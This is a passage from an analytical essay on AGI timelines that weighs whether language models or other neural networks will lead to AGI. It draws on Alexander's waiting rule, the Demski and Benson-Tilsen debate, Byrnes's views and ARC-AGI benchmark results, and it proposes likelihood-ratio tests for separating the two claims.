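For a 25% chance that a successor has arrived, this has to equal 3/4, which makes s equal to t/3. That gives 3 years for language models and a little over 5 for deep learning. Alexander's point is that this is about as long as many people who expect language models to reach AGI think it will take. (He is comparing a 25% chance of finding the idea with their best guesses for AGI, so the two groups still disagree quite a lot.)

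| Age of the approach | 25% chance of a successor | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
| 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |

The formula that gives a one-in-four chance of a successor within three years also gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a long gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Somebody who applied the rule in 1976 would have expected a successor by about 1985. It took 34 years, and the rule would have given a 21% chance of a wait at least that long. This makes it hard to accept Alexander's description of the rule as a useful upper bound, though it doesn't refute the rule itself.

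The starting date also depends on how big a forecaster thinks the missing idea is, which is largely what the critics disagree about. If an idea the size of the 2024 reasoning models were enough, t would be 2 and the 25% point would be eight months.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule also follows from a different assumption: that big ideas arrive at a steady but unknown rate, with every rate equally plausible before looking at the record. This version makes it possible to ask what happens if AGI needs more than one new idea. If it needs k ideas of the same size, the chance of having them all within s years is

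$$\left(\frac{s}{t+s}\right)^{k}$$

With t = 9, there is a 25% chance of having every necessary idea within 3 years if AGI needs one, within 9 years if it needs two, and within about 15 if it needs three. The chance of having them all within 3 years drops to 6% for two ideas and under 2% for three. The next big idea may also be useless for AGI. If half of such ideas are, it takes 6 years rather than 3 to reach a 25% chance of a single useful one.

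Alexander answers the objection that the easy ideas come first by arguing that a field usually gains researchers as its problems get harder, and that the two effects tend to cancel out. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems may soon add to the effort, so he expects a shorter wait than the rule gives. How much shorter depends on how hard the remaining ideas are. If research effort has grown by 20% a year and continues to, and ideas haven't become harder, measuring time in units of effort moves the 25% point from 3 years to about 1.3 years. If each idea takes proportionally more effort than the last, the 25% point stays at 3 years.

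One participant in a 2025 forum debate put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20% if progress in language models fizzled out. His estimate is much less optimistic than the rule, which for t = 9 gives a 53% chance of finding one successor in that time. He went as high as 20% because experiments on the scale of a human lifetime had become affordable. He put a lifetime's computation at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about half of what Chinchilla took to train, and its cost at about $200,000. Another participant saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within 5 or 10 years, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm.

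Building AGI would also take time after the idea is found. Language models took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up, which laboratories have now done. A new method could use their data centres almost immediately. Avoiding the delay is plausible for computing, but much less so for data. RoboJEPA, for example, needed more varied robot data rather than more chips. A method that learns from long experience on a job might need years of such experience. If gathering the data takes five years, the date by which there is a 25% chance of AGI moves from three years away to eight.

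Alexander also expects laboratories to quickly try the proposals "lying around" once scaling hits a wall. This does not fit well with the waiting rule. The wait after a stall could be a few months if a good enough proposal already exists. But if nobody has had the idea yet, the laboratories' willingness to try it makes little difference at first, and they may need much longer than the "few months of confusion" he expects.

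### How much the narrow claim matters to the date

Rejecting the narrow claim lowers the chance of early AGI, but how far depends mostly on the alternative. The following probabilities are only illustrative. Suppose that the broad claim has a probability of 90%. Suppose also that the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 60% if the narrow claim is true, 25% if only the broad claim is, and 2% if neither is. If n is the probability of the narrow claim, the total chance is

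$$0.60\,n + 0.25\,(0.90-n) + 0.02\times 0.10$$

At n = 50%, the three parts are 30%, 10% and 0.2%, or about 40% in total. Cutting n to 20% changes them to 12%, 17.5% and 0.2%, or about 30% in total. The forecaster's confidence in language models falls by more than half, but the chance of AGI by 2030 falls by only about a quarter. The table repeats the calculation for someone who thinks a successor is much less likely to arrive in time.

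| Chance of AGI by 2030 if only the broad claim is true | Total with the narrow claim at 50% | Total with the narrow claim at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 30% |
| 5% | 32% | 16% |

Figures like 25% and 5% could come from the waiting rule. About four years remain until the end of 2030. If engineers need one of those years to scale up a new method, researchers have three years to find it. The rule then gives 25% if one idea is missing and 6% if two are. A critic who thinks AGI is far away because language models will fail also needs an argument of this kind, since that failure alone accounts for only part of the delay.

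The calculation keeps the other probabilities fixed, which may be wrong. If someone lowers the probability of the narrow claim because language models have started to improve more slowly, AGI by 2030 also becomes less likely in the case where language models do lead to AGI. If that chance falls from 60% to 40%, the total in the first row is about 26% instead of 30%. A visible stall could also push researchers toward alternatives and raise the 25%.

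Conversely, if 2030 ends without AGI, then on the original numbers the probability of the narrow claim falls from 50% to about 33%, while that of the broad claim falls only from 90% to about 84%. Somebody who had expected language models to lead to AGI quickly should then give more weight to other neural networks, even if no experiment had found a specific fault in language models.

### Whether language models help or hinder the search

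*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a forum post on AI progress, treats the time until a better paradigm as a separate factor from the progress of language models. It also distinguishes reaching AGI from automating research within the language-model paradigm. Language models might automate that research and design ever better language models without any of them becoming AGI. In the middle row of the table of claims, where another gradient-trained network reaches AGI first, the timeline depends on whether language models can also help find a different paradigm.

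Researchers already use language models to write code and run experiments, so there is little doubt that the models help to some extent. The overall gain depends on how much of the work consists of these tasks. Suppose that a project takes 100 weeks, half of them spent on programming and experiments, and that AI makes this half 20 times faster. The project now takes 52.5 weeks, making research only 1.9 times faster. If programming and experiments had taken 90 of the 100 weeks, the project would take 14.5 weeks, and research would be about 7 times faster. An automated coder could therefore speed up a laboratory that has plenty of ideas to test much more than one that has run out of them.

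Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger objection, that current systems may be unable to invent the architectures that could reach AGI because a new paradigm requires conceptual leaps that only people can reliably make. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued similarly that language models are bad at moving far outside established knowledge, and that scaling won't fix this. Another reader replied that people find such leaps difficult too, so the difficulty alone doesn't show that the current paradigm is insufficient.

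Byrnes expects language models to remain helpful tools in the search, comparable to a search engine or PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis to explain how a fairly simple learning algorithm could have gone undiscovered despite large rewards in AI, since a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the hypothesis. The next year, Alpöge proved it with Claude's help. The example now also shows that a language model can contribute a great deal to finding something people had long missed. A learning algorithm is harder to check than a Lean proof, but a program can at least run it on small problems and measure the result. The main risk is that a method works at small scale but fails at large scale, or that a good method looks useless until somebody scales it up.

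Language models may also have delayed their successor by drawing away the researchers who would have looked for it. In 2024 Chollet estimated that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by about five to ten years, because frontier laboratories had stopped publishing their research and excitement about language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". LeCun has a similar complaint. Observer reports that he calls Silicon Valley "LLM-pilled" and its systems a "monoculture".

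This view is reasonable, although Chollet and LeCun have an interest in it because both lead projects that compete with language models. If few people have been looking for a successor to the transformer, its nine years in the lead are weak evidence that one is hard to find. But excitement about language models has also paid for data centres that a successor could use, and it probably helped LeCun's company raise money. The delay Chollet describes could also end quickly if language models stalled, because the researchers working on them would need something else to work on.

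### Byrnes on a sudden arrival

Trends in language models would give little warning of the kind of AI that Byrnes expects. He argues that the brain's learning algorithm must be simple enough for the genome to specify, and that humans used this one design, unchanged, to invent farming, science and rockets. An AI with a similar algorithm would have to learn from scratch until it reached human understanding, as AlphaZero did in Go, and would probably look unimpressive for most of that time. But Byrnes thinks that once it could reach human level, more training and a little more research would take it well beyond.

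Byrnes guesses that going from a clearly AGI-relevant system to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and no more than about two years of calendar time. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes also thinks a single gaming graphics chip might be enough to train and run a human-level system. If so, scaling would add almost no time to the forecast, and tens of thousands of groups could build the system once they knew how. But this doesn't mean anyone will discover the method sooner. He usually guesses that superintelligence is 5 to 25 years away, which is later than many forecasts based on language models.

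The hardware estimate is the most doubtful part. One commenter pointed out that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which would fill 100 terabytes at one byte each, while a gaming chip has a few tens of gigabytes of memory. Byrnes bases his lower figure on his own view of which computations the brain performs. If that figure is several thousand times too low, the successor would need a data centre, and its developers would be easier to identify in advance.

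Byrnes also concedes that technologies with large potential profits rarely advance by sudden leaps that someone could have made years earlier, though he lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Usually a crude version works a little, attracts money and improves in public, as language models did. He replies that slow improvement needs a bottleneck that lets a system look promising but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. Data might be such a bottleneck, since even a fast learner has to wait for the results of a clinical trial or a harvest.

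### One missing idea or many

If AGI needs many new ideas, it could be a long way off even if each idea spreads quickly. In a 2025 written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind probably requires a number of separate algorithmic ideas. In his view, evolution found them through an enormous search, and people have found only a few. He doesn't think the success of language models is strong evidence that we have most of the rest. A forecaster who doesn't know how many ideas are missing should therefore spread her probability over a long period. Benson-Tilsen puts the chance that the leading laboratories' current work leads to AGI by 2030 at less than 4%.

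Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. His main evidence was that laboratories change their methods when the old ones reach a limit. Training on human preferences moved the limit from what people write to what they can recognise as good, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers moved it again. The first of these major changes came in late 2022 and the second in 2024, and Demski saw no reason to expect such changes to stop.

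A participant in an earlier discussion compared this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which every solution reveals another problem. Demski accepted the comparison but thought it supported his side. In AI safety, one missed problem could be fatal, whereas researchers trying to make a system more capable can fail and try again. They also don't have to solve every problem themselves if language models become good enough to take over part of the research.

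Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up this work, but he doubted that it would more than double the speed of the research that matters. He has in mind ideas that most scientists never have and that even a genius has only a few times. These ideas are also hard to learn from text, because scientists publish their results and leave out most of the false starts and discarded thoughts that led to them. In his view, the abilities of language models show that the models are surprisingly general, but also that tasks such as conversation need less general intelligence than people had assumed. He thinks most people draw only the first conclusion.

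Demski agreed with much of this. He said that in 2016 he too would have expected such fluent conversation to come with more understanding. He described attempts to prove new theorems in which a model assumed what it was supposed to prove, and suspected that this happened mainly because of how developers train models to please users. The Riemann proof fits his diagnosis fairly well, since a strict checker and better training removed most of the problem in one field. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because Benson-Tilsen could reply that proving a known conjecture is different from inventing the concepts for a new kind of mind.

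The main disagreement is over what counts as an idea. If RL on checkable answers is one of the ideas that AGI needs, researchers have been finding such ideas every few years, and the remaining ones may not take long. If it is only a better way to use a model that still lacks all of them, a forecaster can learn almost nothing from those discoveries about how often researchers find the ideas AGI needs. The waiting rule can't settle this, because someone has to decide which past advances count before applying it.

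The two views also give different forecasts for the years after 2030. Demski thinks that progress has depended on rapid growth in computing investment, which can't continue past about 2030 unless something quite extreme happens. If superintelligence has not arrived by then, he expects its probability per year to drop sharply, both because growth will be slower and because its absence will be evidence against deep learning. Benson-Tilsen's view gives no reason to expect such a drop, because on that view the missing ideas never depended much on the size of data centres.

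## Observations that would tell the two claims apart

Demski and Benson-Tilsen looked at the same successes of language models and made very different forecasts. This can happen when an observation is about equally likely on both views. To tell the broad claim from the narrow one, a forecaster needs observations that are more likely under one claim than under the other.

### How much an observation should count

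The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of an observation E if hypothesis A is true, divided by its probability if hypothesis B is true, and it multiplies the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

The narrow claim implies the broad one, so it is more useful to compare the three possible cores of the first AGI. In the earlier illustration, these were a language model (50%), another network trained by gradient descent (35%) and something else (15%). Suppose a new language model breaks records in mathematics and programming, and a forecaster had given this probabilities of 90%, 80% and 40% in the three cases. The likelihood ratio between language models and other networks is 90/80, or about 1.1, so the odds between them move only from 1.4 to 1.6. The table compares this with a much less likely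 event, a network that never learned from language beating language models at programming.

| Observation | Probability if the core is a language model | If it is another gradient-trained network | If it is something else | Narrow claim afterwards | Broad claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model sets new records | 90% | 80% | 40% | 57% | 92% |
| A non-language network wins at programming | 5% | 30% | 10% | 17% | 90% |

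The new records raise the probability of both claims by about seven percentage points, taken mostly from "something else". Faster chips, better optimisers and larger budgets help almost any neural network, so people who hold either claim expect good years for AI. The programming result would lower the probability of the narrow claim by two thirds and still raise that of the broad one.

These probabilities are invented, and someone who chooses them after seeing the result can make almost any result look expected. People usually guard against this by writing the probabilities down first. Chollet did something close to this with his ARC puzzles.

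### What ARC-AGI was meant to show

In June 2024 Chollet and Knoop launched a prize of over $1 million for solving ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI. According to The Decoder, they wanted to steer research back toward AGI and away from systems that apply memorised patterns. At the launch, Chollet told Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% within a year. He added that a high score would mean little if developers had trained the model on millions of similar puzzles. He said he would change his mind if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new.

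OpenAI's o3 passed 80% that December, though only with a very large amount of computing. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original puzzles and 90.4% on version 2, a harder set from 2025, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the improvement to reasoning before answering, and reports that the latest models that don't reason first still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. This is good evidence for the middle form of the narrow claim and against the strongest form, in which pretraining alone is enough.

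Chollet's reservation about similar puzzles also turned out to matter. The foundation believes that frontier models have trained on a lot of ARC-like data, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle made only of numbers, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses these colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

### Version 3 and its scores

Version 3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games instead of static puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and even the goal. The score for a level is

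$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where h is the number of actions a fairly good first-time human player needed and a is the number the AI used, with a cap slightly above 100%. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

A score of 30% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean that a model won 30% of the games. The slogan that humans score 100% is also misleading, because it means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

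The following scores are all from private games with ARC Prize's standard set-up. They were published in ARC Prize's paper, its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its page on Opus 5, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and in Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | Version 3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
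| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The whole rise took less than six months. (The figure for Opus 4.6 was 0.25% at the launch, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports. ARC Prize revised the scoring rule in April.)

### Why Astra has two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games. In the standard set-up, a model can carry only its written notes from one move to the next. The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises old material when the conversation gets too long.

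| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its own best standard score by 34 points. TNW also warns that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% uses scores from different set-ups. Sol would have gained from better memory too. OpenAI raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by turning on the same two features.

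Chollet accepts such features. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out software built for the benchmark but considers general settings that every customer can use fair if testers report them and their cost. The adapter also leaves the pretrained model in place, so it counts as an ordinary add-on, and both of Astra's scores are evidence about the middle form of the narrow claim. The gap between the scores shows how much memory matters to a language model, but not whether another kind of network would do better.

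### How ARC Prize reads the result

Astra did better than ARC Prize had expected of any AI this soon. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, January 2026) said that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation that leads to "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. It argued that AI reasoning worked only where a model already had enough knowledge, and that AGI needed new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. Before version 3 launched, ARC Prize had also guessed that AI systems would keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could finish. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

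In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt calls the model "a meaningful step change". ARC Prize counts the result as progress toward generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. At high effort with the adapter, Astra cost about $340 a game to run, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

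Astra comes close to meeting the condition Chollet set in 2024, since each private game was new and the model worked out its rules while playing. Suppose this result was twice as likely if language models will lead to AGI as if they won't. The probability of the narrow claim then rises from 50% to 67%. But training on similar games would make the ratio smaller, and some evidence suggests that Opus 5, whose developers could study the public games, had such training. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on version 3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. If the same is partly true of Astra and the ratio is only 1.3, the probability of the narrow claim rises to 57%.

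### Tiny networks that never saw language

Some of the most surprising ARC results of 2025 came from networks with no pretraining. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, keeps a draft answer and a list of numbers used as scratch memory. It updates the memory several times, uses it to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts from random parameters for every puzzle and runs gradient descent for about 20 minutes on a gaming chip to find a short description of that puzzle.

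| System | Parameters | Pretrained | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | No | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | No | 45% | 8% |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 4 billion | Yes | Not reported | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Undisclosed | Yes | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. Even so, a network with about 1/570 of NVARC's parameters scored a third as high as NVARC on version 2. In the summer of 2025, a small image network trained by RL won a preview contest for version 3 with a score of 12.58%. It did this by learning which actions would change the screen. The contest used only three hidden games, so this score isn't comparable with the frontier models' scores.

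These networks can solve many ARC puzzles without having learned from language. This supports the broad claim but gives little reason to prefer it to the narrow one, because someone who expects a language model to become AGI can accept that a specialised network can be more efficient at one kind of puzzle, just as a chess engine is at chess. Making the Tiny Recursive Model a thousand times larger would not give it knowledge unrelated to the puzzles it was trained on, such as what a contract is.

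### Five further tests

A more informative test needs a result that language models and other networks would probably not share. The table gives five candidates.

| Test | Expected if the core is a language model | Expected if it is another gradient-trained network | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL gains in work no program can check | They spread to such work | They stay near the trained tasks | Mostly near the trained tasks |
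| Lasting learning on the job | Language models catch up with new employees | They level off, and another network doesn't | Works within a game, unproven over months |
| A new physical skill in human-like practice time | Policies built on language models learn about as fast as any | A network trained on video or action gets there first | No clear success by either |
| Programming or mathematics at equal compute | Language models keep winning | Another network wins before AGI | No known win by another network |
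| Progress while compute grows | It continues until AGI | It may stall first | No stall |

To test whether RL gains spread, a developer could name in advance a kind of work that its RL doesn't target, such as planning the reorganisation of a hospital department. Professionals would then compare the model's plans from before and after RL on mathematics and code, without knowing which were which. The work needs to be untargeted because developers can also improve a model one field at a time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that investment will decide which fields come next. After a few years of this, a model might do well at hundreds of jobs even though training on one had hardly helped with the others. That could still lead to AGI, but every new job would need its own training data and grader.

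The fairest test of learning on the job would compare a system with people who start the same work on the same day. After six months, an examiner would check how much each had improved since the first month and whether they could still do the first month's tasks. Chollet gave Patel an early example of how much learning during use can matter. Jack Cole's language model, which had only 240 million parameters, scored about 35% on ARC with further training on each test puzzle and 1–2% without it. But training a separate version for each puzzle isn't lasting learning. Astra's adapter preserves what the model works out during one game, also far short of six months. If no system passed, that would count against optimistic timelines but wouldn't separate the two claims.

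Learning a physical skill is the weakest of these tests because AGI doesn't need a body. LeCun told the RAISE conference in 2026 that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as industrial video, and that this is why nobody has a domestic robot, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. "Completely useless" is too strong, since some robot policies are built on language models, but no robot learns like a teenager in her first 20 hours of driving. Robots will probably continue to fall short whichever claim is true, so a clear difference between the two approaches would be more informative, for example if a network trained on video learned to operate an unfamiliar digger in 20 hours while policies built on language models needed 1,000.

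A contest at equal compute would separate the claims best, but it is the hardest test to arrange. The ARC contest on the website Kaggle partly meets this condition, since entries run offline on one processor for nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). One of the three entries to win a prize in the first round used GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, and ARC Prize notes that its best run had all of the entry's extra machinery turned off. However, Kaggle limits only the compute an entry uses to play, not the compute used to pretrain the language model. A fair contest would give each design the same total compute, including pretraining, say 10²⁴ operations, and then test it on new programming problems. Few people would commit that much compute to an unproven design. If nobody holds such a contest, language models will remain unbeaten,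 but that is only weak evidence for them.

A stall would matter only if training compute were still growing, because scaling laws predict that a model will stop improving when its compute stops growing. The stall would also have to appear on tasks with room for improvement. Astra can't improve much on 99.9%, so a flat score there would show only that the games had become too easy. One reasonable standard would be a tenfold increase in training compute with no clear gain on several tests that still have room for improvement. The absence of a stall so far is only mild evidence for the narrow claim, because language models could keep improving until another kind of network overtakes them.

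### Predictions with dates

Few people on either side have made checkable predictions. New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) quotes a January 2026 New York Times report in which LeCun expects the industry to hit a dead end eventually, after years of work and hundreds of billions of dollars. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, the prediction can't be proved wrong.

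| Forecaster | Prediction | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Alberto, July 2026 | If the trend continues, models will saturate version 3 of ARC-AGI | End of 2026 (Astra did so in September, with the adapter) |
| A forum commenter | Language models automate AI research, or a new paradigm is probably necessary | 2030–2032 |
| LeCun, reportedly, June 2026 | Language models will be largely obsolete within five years | Mid-2031 |
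| LeCun, 2026 lecture at Brown | At best, people will be convinced within five years that AI is on a good path to human-level intelligence | 2031 |
| Another forum commenter | 65% that language models are the key paradigm, if AGI arrives before 2035 | 2035 |

LeCun's forecast that language models will be obsolete within five years needs a definition of "obsolete", because by 2031 they could lose their place in robots and factories and still write most of the world's software. The Brown remark comes from *Yann LeCun Declares LLMs a 'Dead End' for Human-Level AI*, an account on an AI news site that may be unreliable. If it is accurate, it fits poorly with the obsolescence forecast, because a successor that is at best on "a good path" in 2031 is unlikely to have replaced language models everywhere. It might still have replaced them in some products without being close to human level.

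The forum proposal is easier to use because it has a deadline and a reason for it. Like Demski, its author expects the growth of computing to slow, and expects this by about 2030–2032, when more computing will require new chip factories. The author also expects easily available training data to run out. Language models that had not fully automated AI research by then would be past their fastest period of growth.

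Suppose that the chance of full automation by the end of 2032 is 85% if the narrow claim is true and 40% if it is false. If automation has not arrived by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.15/0.60, or one to four, and the probability of the narrow claim falls from 50% to 20%. If it has arrived, the ratio is 0.85/0.40, and the probability rises from 50% to only 68%. The rise is limited because automation could arrive even if the narrow claim is false, since a language model that can do AI research might design a different kind of successor. A deliberate slowdown before the deadline would make a missed deadline much weaker evidence against the narrow claim.

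### If language models absorb world models step by step

Observations may never clearly separate the two claims, because frontier systems could move away from language models gradually. Suppose that a system in 2027 adds an encoder trained on video, its successor in 2028 adds a learned world model that scores plans, and the 2029 version spends half of its training compute on that world model. No single release would refute the narrow claim, yet the last one might no longer have a language model as its core. Benchmark trends wouldn't reveal the change either if, as *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts, a new paradigm starts wherever language models stop working and improves at the same rate.

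The core test could still settle the matter. Suppose the full system completes 80 of 100 unfamiliar jobs. It completes 60 without the learned world model, but only 10 when the language model is replaced by a small model that only translates instructions. The language model is then the core. If removing either part cuts the number of completed jobs to about 15, the test can't identify a single core.

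Researchers already run experiments of this kind on small systems. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compares four variants of a coding agent on version 3, using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. *Schema* (2026) tests agents that infer a program for an unknown game's rules and, on ten of the 25 public games, tests them with parts of the method removed. The core of these systems is still a language model that writes its own world model. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code in a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the guards' patrols, and a third to check its predictions against what happened.

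### What would count against both claims

Evidence against both claims would have to concern gradient descent itself. If language models, video models and RL agents all stopped improving at about the same level while their computing power and data kept growing, a shared fault in how they learn would be a natural explanation. A general learner with no trained network at its core would be more direct evidence. Suppose one of Ndea's symbolic programs matched Astra on new games and then learned several office jobs. Suppose also that a forecaster had given this a 1% chance if either kind of network will be the core of the first AGI, and a 20% chance if neither will. The forecaster's probability for the broad claim would then fall from 85% to about 22%.

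So far, progress on ARC has moved from program search toward deep learning. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and similar programs dominated for the next three years. In 2024, networks that trained further on each puzzle reached 53.5%. A year later, CompressARC used gradient descent to do what had seemed to require a search through programs.
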